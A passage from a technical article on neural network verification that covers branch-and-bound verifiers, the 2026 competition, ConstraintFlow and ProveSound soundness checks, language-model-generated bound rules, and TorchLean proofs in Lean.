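Splitting works well here because the networks have few inputs. The quadrotor problems have six, so cutting each input's range into ten pieces gives a million boxes. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second. Even an MNIST image has too many pixels to split this way, so these results don't apply to image classifiers.

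### Inside complete verifiers

For larger inputs, complete verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead. The verifier first computes DeepPoly-style bounds. If they don't prove the property, it splits on the sign of an unstable ReLU's input, drops each case it proves and splits the others again. This method, called branch and bound, may compute bounds for a very large number of cases, so each computation has to be fast.

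Most of these tools tune the slopes of the ReLU lines instead of using DeepPoly's fixed choice. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, report that α-CROWN underlies α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the two most recent competitions before their paper. Their own program, Luna, is a C++ version of α-CROWN, and it shows how much of DeepPoly remains in the newer method:

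1. Luna computes interval bounds for the whole network to find the stable ReLUs.
2. It substitutes back from the neurons that are still unstable, choosing the lower lines by DeepPoly's area rule. (For a tie, it chooses slope 1 where DeepPoly chooses 0.)
3. It uses those slopes as the starting point for gradient descent and repeats the analysis after each adjustment, 20 times in the published experiments.

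Luna tunes the slopes separately for the output's lower and upper bounds, because the best slopes for one can be poor for the other. Changing the slopes to tighten an output bound can also loosen the ranges of some hidden neurons, so Luna keeps the tightest range it has found for each hidden neuron.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition. On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems within five minutes each, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On GPUs, both finished all the problems, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast. Finished problems again include those answered "unknown", so these figures measure speed rather than how many properties were proved. Luna works on its own as an incomplete verifier, and its integration into the complete verifier Marabou is still in progress.

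In the 2026 competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, ERAN did not take part, but several of the 13 ranked tools used bounds of DeepPoly's type:

| Place | Tool | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | tuned linear bounds, extra joint constraints, branch and bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | tuned ReLU slopes, zonotopes, exact solver, branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound |
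| 4 | NeuralSAT | tuned linear bounds, search based on logic solvers |
| 9 | SuperSimple | adversarial attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent. PyRAT's third place shows that zonotopes are still competitive when combined with a good search.

SuperSimple is the entry closest to DeepPoly used alone. It looks for a counterexample with an attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN's fixed lines and then with tuned ones. If neither gives a proof, it returns "unknown". It never splits the problem, and it ran without a GPU. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered it as a baseline to see how many problems such simple methods could solve.

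SuperSimple finished ahead of four other tools, but its rank overstates how much the bounds alone can prove. It attempted all 30 sets of problems, while those four attempted between 11 and 17. It also earned points for counterexamples, which come from the attack and not from the bounds.

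## Can a computer check or write the transformers?

DeepPoly's soundness proof handles each operation separately, so every new operation needs a new proof. That proof must hold for any network that contains the operation and any bounds the verifier might have stored. Few people can write such proofs, and even experts make mistakes. The published proof for sigmoid and tanh, for example, has the gap described earlier. Programmers also modify the rules to save time, and the original proofs don't cover the modified versions.

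### DeepPoly in twenty lines

In 2024 Singh and colleagues designed ConstraintFlow, a language for writing down a certifier's mathematics without its implementation. Their first DeepPoly program had 13 lines, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation. A version from the following year has 20:

- Line 1 lists what the verifier stores for each neuron ($l$, $u$, $L$ and $U$) and states that the neuron's value lies within all four bounds.
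- Lines 2 to 8 define helper functions, including the sign rule and back-substitution.
- Lines 9 to 19 give the rules for affine neurons and ReLUs.
- Line 20 tells the verifier to apply the rules from the input layer to the output.

Linear expressions are a basic type in the language, so a programmer can add two of them with a plus sign instead of managing arrays of coefficients. The ReLU rule is close to the way one would write it on paper. With $l$ and $u$ as the stored bounds of the input $x_j$, the new entry $(l_i, u_i, L_i, U_i)$ is

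$$
\begin{cases}
(l,\; u,\; x_j,\; x_j) & \text{if } l > 0,\\
(0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0) & \text{if } u < 0,\\
\bigl(0,\; u,\; 0,\; \tfrac{u(x_j - l)}{u - l}\bigr) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

This is a simplified DeepPoly, because an unstable ReLU always gets the lower line 0 and never $x_j$. (The printed rule also has a slip. If $l$ and $u$ are both 0, the last case applies and divides 0 by 0. Testing for $l \ge 0$, as the original DeepPoly does, avoids this.)

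The language has a construct called `traverse` for back-substitution. The programmer gives it a direction, an order for replacing neurons, a stopping condition, and a rule for what replaces each neuron. To stop two layers back instead of at the input, the programmer changes only the stopping condition.

### A small network that stands for every network

In 2025 Singh and colleagues added ProveSound, a tool that checks whether the rules in a ConstraintFlow program are sound. It uses Z3, an automated solver for logical formulas. Z3 needs a formula with a fixed list of unknowns, but the rules must be sound for every network, with any number of neurons in any arrangement.

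ProveSound avoids this by including only the neurons that a rule uses, which for a ReLU are the input and the output. It represents their values and stored bounds as unknowns, and assumes nothing about the rest of the network. Singh and colleagues call the result a symbolic DNN. If the rule is sound for every value of these unknowns, it is sound wherever a ReLU occurs.

Some rules need more neurons. Suppose that a programmer wants to save time later by storing, for a ReLU whose input is never negative, an upper constraint that is already substituted one layer back. This rule has to look inside the input's own upper constraint, which could be any linear expression in earlier neurons. ProveSound therefore writes it out as

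$$U_p = r_1 + r_2 n_1 + r_3 n_2,$$

where $p$ is the input, the coefficients are unknown, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are new neurons with unknown bounds of their own. It then applies the sign rule to each term, as the certifier would. The formula contains both possibilities for each coefficient, $r_2 U_{n_1}$ if $r_2 \ge 0$ and $r_2 L_{n_1}$ otherwise. Two terms are enough for an illustration, and a setting in ProveSound determines how many it really uses.

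The proof that these small networks cover all real ones was written by hand and takes up part of a 111-page paper. But it applies to every rule written in the language, so nobody has to repeat it for a new operation.

### The query for an unstable ReLU

Let $p$ be the value of the ReLU's input and $c$ the value of its output. ProveSound assumes that the input's entry is correct and that the ReLU does what it should:

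$$l \le p \le u, \qquad L_p \le p \le U_p, \qquad c = \max(0, p), \qquad l < 0 < u.$$

It then fills in the new entry from the rule and requires the output to lie within all four new bounds:

$$0 \le c \le u \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le c \le \frac{u(p - l)}{u - l}.$$

Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy the assumptions but violate the requirement. The hand proof for ReLU showed that none exist when $p$ is between $l$ and $u$, so this case of the rule is sound for every network.

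Suppose the programmer forgets part of the upper line and writes $up/(u - l)$. Z3 could then return a specific input range and value at which the rule fails, such as $l = -1$, $u = 2$ and $p = 1$. The ReLU outputs 1 there, but the faulty line allows at most $\tfrac23$.

The requirement uses the four-bound definition of soundness, so a stored lower bound of 0 satisfies it whichever lower line the rule uses. A ProveSound proof therefore doesn't establish DeepPoly's original domain invariant.

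### Checking a loop of unknown length

ProveSound can't write out every round of back-substitution, because there is one round per layer and the number of layers is unknown. The programmer therefore supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. For the lower bound of a neuron $n$, the invariant is $e \le n$, where $e$ is the current expression.

ProveSound first checks that the invariant holds at the start. For an affine neuron, $e$ begins as the weighted sum the network computes, so $e = n$.

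The next check takes any expression $e = v + \sum_j a_j n_j$ that satisfies $e \le n$ and performs one round of replacements. Z3 must prove that the new expression is still at most $n$, given that each $n_j$ lies within its own bounds. This is the induction step from the hand proof.

If both checks succeed, ProveSound replaces the loop with a new expression that represents its result. This expression has unknown coefficients and is assumed only to satisfy $e \le n$ and the stopping condition. ProveSound then checks that inserting the stored numerical bounds into the expression gives a valid lower bound.

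An incorrect invariant can't cause a false proof, because one of the checks fails. But an invariant that is true but too weak can prevent ProveSound from proving a sound rule. ProveSound may also fail to prove sound rules that call an external solver, because it uses only a general condition on the solver's answer. Singh and colleagues prove that the method is complete for programs that use neither invariants nor external solvers, meaning that ProveSound can in principle prove any rule that is sound for all networks within the size limits.

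### What ProveSound verified

Singh and colleagues checked rules from DeepPoly, DeepZ, interval propagation and several other certifiers. To test whether ProveSound would catch mistakes, they also inserted random bugs into the rules. Here are some of the times for DeepPoly on a laptop processor, excluding the time to generate the query:

| Operation | Inputs | Verifying the correct rule | Finding an inserted bug |
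|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1.5 s | 0.07 s |
| HardSigmoid | 1 | 2.2 s | 0.15 s |
| Absolute value | 1 | 5.3 s | 0.07 s |
| Multiplication | 2 | 2.1 s | 0.13 s |
| Max-pooling | up to 10 | 197 s | 1,396 s |
| Affine | up to 2,048 | 890 s | 9.8 s |

The affine rule takes longest to verify because its query has thousands of terms and includes the invariant checks. It takes fifteen minutes, which is acceptable because nobody has to repeat the proof for each network. The proof covers networks with any number of layers, as long as no layer is wider than the chosen width.

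ProveSound also verified certifiers that had no earlier proof. One is PolyZ, which stores both a DeepPoly entry and a zonotope for each neuron and keeps the tighter of the two ranges.

The bug-finding results are weaker evidence than the proofs because random changes to a formula are often easy to refute and may not resemble the mistakes experts make.

The results do not cover sigmoid and tanh. ConstraintFlow can express the rules for both, but these rules involve exponentials, for which the verification problem may be undecidable. They therefore still depend on hand proofs.

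ProveSound doesn't check whether a rule is useful. HardSwish is an activation function that returns 0 below $-3$, $x$ above 3, and $x(x+3)/6$ in between. For the input range $[-4, 4]$, the verified DeepPoly rule gives the upper bound $4(x + 4)$. At $x = 4$ this bound is 32, but HardSwish outputs 4. The line $0.5(x + 4)$ is also a valid upper bound and gives exactly 4 there. The rule seems to be missing a division by $u - l$, but ProveSound accepts it because the bound is still sound.

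The proofs apply to the ConstraintFlow program and assume exact real arithmetic. They don't cover the C code in ERAN or the compiler that turns ConstraintFlow programs into running verifiers. A certifier could pass every check in ProveSound and still return a wrong bound because of a compiler bug or a rounding error.

### Rules written by language models

With an automatic checker, people don't have to trust whoever proposes a rule, so in November 2025 Gu and colleagues had language models write the rules. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, which are all now well behind the best models.

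The model receives a description of the operation, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two example rules, and proposes several candidates. A conventional program checks each candidate for errors such as unmatched brackets or undefined names, and sends faulty ones to a second model for repair. ProveSound then tests the valid candidates. If none is sound, the next prompt includes the best unsound candidate so far, with its counterexamples and a score for how wrong it is.

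Their main example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 below $-3$, 1 above 3, and $x/6 + 1/2$ in between. The hardest case is an input range that extends past both corners. Llama 4 Maverick proposed the same line for both constraints, the chord joining the two ends of the graph. On $[-4, 4]$ this is $x/8 + 1/2$, which is wrong at both corners:

| $x$ | HardSigmoid | Proposed line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
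| $-3$ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| $0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $3$ | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

To score a candidate, the system samples points from the ranges where Z3 found a failure and measures how far the correct output lies outside the proposed bounds. It multiplies each error by a weight that is larger where the function is steeper, and takes the largest result. On $[-4, 4]$, the weight at the corners is about 0.114 and the score is 0.014. Two other failing ranges have higher scores, so the candidate's overall score is 0.023.

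Valid constraints for $[-4, 4]$ are

$$\tfrac17(x + 3) \;\le\; \text{HardSigmoid}(x) \;\le\; \tfrac17(x + 4).$$

Another candidate used these lines but had an algebra mistake in a different case. For ranges that extend past only the left corner, it multiplied the slope of the upper line by $l$. The counterexample was $x = 1.5$ in the range $[-4, 2]$, where HardSigmoid is 0.75 and the proposed upper line is about $-0.28$.

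The system replaces its best failed rule only if a new one improves the score by at least 0.0001. Gu and colleagues prove that a search starting from a score of 0.023 therefore reaches a sound rule after at most 230 improvements. The proof assumes that the model keeps finding improvements, which isn't guaranteed. The score can be a rough measure because it only guides the search, while ProveSound determines whether a rule is accepted.

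GPT-5 wrote a sound HardSigmoid rule without needing counterexamples. GPT-4o needed some feedback, and the other two models needed considerably more. When Gu and colleagues removed the score from Llama 4 Maverick's prompts, most of its rules were valid code but unsound. When they also removed the repair step, it often produced invalid code. They repeated each task and reported the best run, so the results don't show how reliably the models succeed.

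### How good are the generated rules?

Gu and colleagues then used GPT-5's rules to certify image classifiers. On MNIST every pixel could change by up to 0.005, and on CIFAR-10 a single pixel could change by up to 0.8. These are the percentages of correctly classified images that DeepPoly certified on some fully connected networks:

| Images | Activation | Layers × width | GPT-5's rule | Hand-written rule |
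|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 9 × 200 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| MNIST | HardTanh | 5 × 100 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | HardTanh | 7 × 1,024 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| MNIST | HardSigmoid | 3 × 50 | 20.6 | not compared |
| MNIST | HardSigmoid | 5 × 100 | 60.9 | not compared |
| MNIST | HardSwish | 3 × 50 | 26.5 | not compared |
| MNIST | ELU | 3 × 100 | 14.0 | not compared |

GPT-5's rules matched the hand-written ones in every comparison because they were the same rules in different notation. This shows that the model can reproduce known rules, but not that it can improve on them.

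Gu and colleagues report that no hand-written DeepPoly rule existed for HardSigmoid or HardSwish, but the ProveSound paper had published and verified rules for both seven months earlier. The prompt includes helper functions from the published HardSwish rule. A direct comparison was therefore possible, and without one it is hard to tell whether the 20.6% figure reflects a loose rule or a fragile network.

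GPT-5 also wrote rules for GELU, ELU and sigmoid, which Z3 can't check, so Gu and colleagues checked them by hand. Their description of the GELU rule takes the concrete bounds from the two ends of the input range because it assumes GELU is monotonic, which, as noted earlier, is false. On $[-2, -0.5]$ this gives a lower bound of $-0.046$ and an upper bound of $-0.154$, which is an empty interval. The rule as described is therefore unsound, and automatic checking is meant to prevent this kind of error. If the tested code follows the description, the GELU results, which reach 100% on several networks, may include false proofs.

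The sigmoid rule is sound but loose. When the input range contains zero, its lower and upper bounds are the constants 0 and 1, a gap of 1. On $[-1, 2]$, the rule in the original DeepPoly paper has a gap of about 0.3. The precision tests don't include sigmoid networks.

### Putting the network inside a proof checker

ProveSound checks a certifier's rules but not the network to be certified. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network itself in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. Verification usually works on a copy of the trained network exported to another file format, and this copy can differ from the original in details such as padding. TorchLean uses the same definition to run the network, compute its gradients and state theorems about its outputs.

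TorchLean propagates bounds through this network in three ways: with intervals, with linear bounds carried forward, and with linear bounds substituted backwards from the property, as in CROWN and DeepPoly. George and colleagues say without qualification that the interval pass is proved sound, but for the linear methods they say the proofs cover only some operations, with cruder bounds or no support for the others. So Lean has checked parts of a DeepPoly-style analysis, but not a complete verifier.

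The alternative is to have an ordinary verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, compute the bounds and export them with the slopes it chose. A checker written in Lean then repeats each step and accepts the result only if the bounds agree. Bugs in the verifier can't cause a false proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the verifier being correct. This approach also avoids having to prove anything about how the slopes were tuned.

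On 30 MNIST problems, TorchLean's interval pass proved none and its linear bounds proved 6, with or without tuned slopes. An external α-CROWN program found bounds good enough for 13, but these count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker has repeated them. In another test, the checker certified 318 of 360 small images of digits, but that classifier was linear, so the test didn't require relaxing any ReLUs.

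Other proof assistants have similar projects. George and colleagues mention a tool that imports networks into Isabelle and proves properties about them, and a verified converter that imports networks into Coq.

TorchLean still leaves a gap between its theorems and the numbers a computer produces. The checks on the 30 MNIST problems used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which are fast but opaque to Lean's kernel. George and colleagues also wrote a model of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean and proved that its basic operations round correctly as long as no value overflows. It remains an assumption that a particular processor or GPU behaves like this model. The model is also very slow. One step in designing a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.
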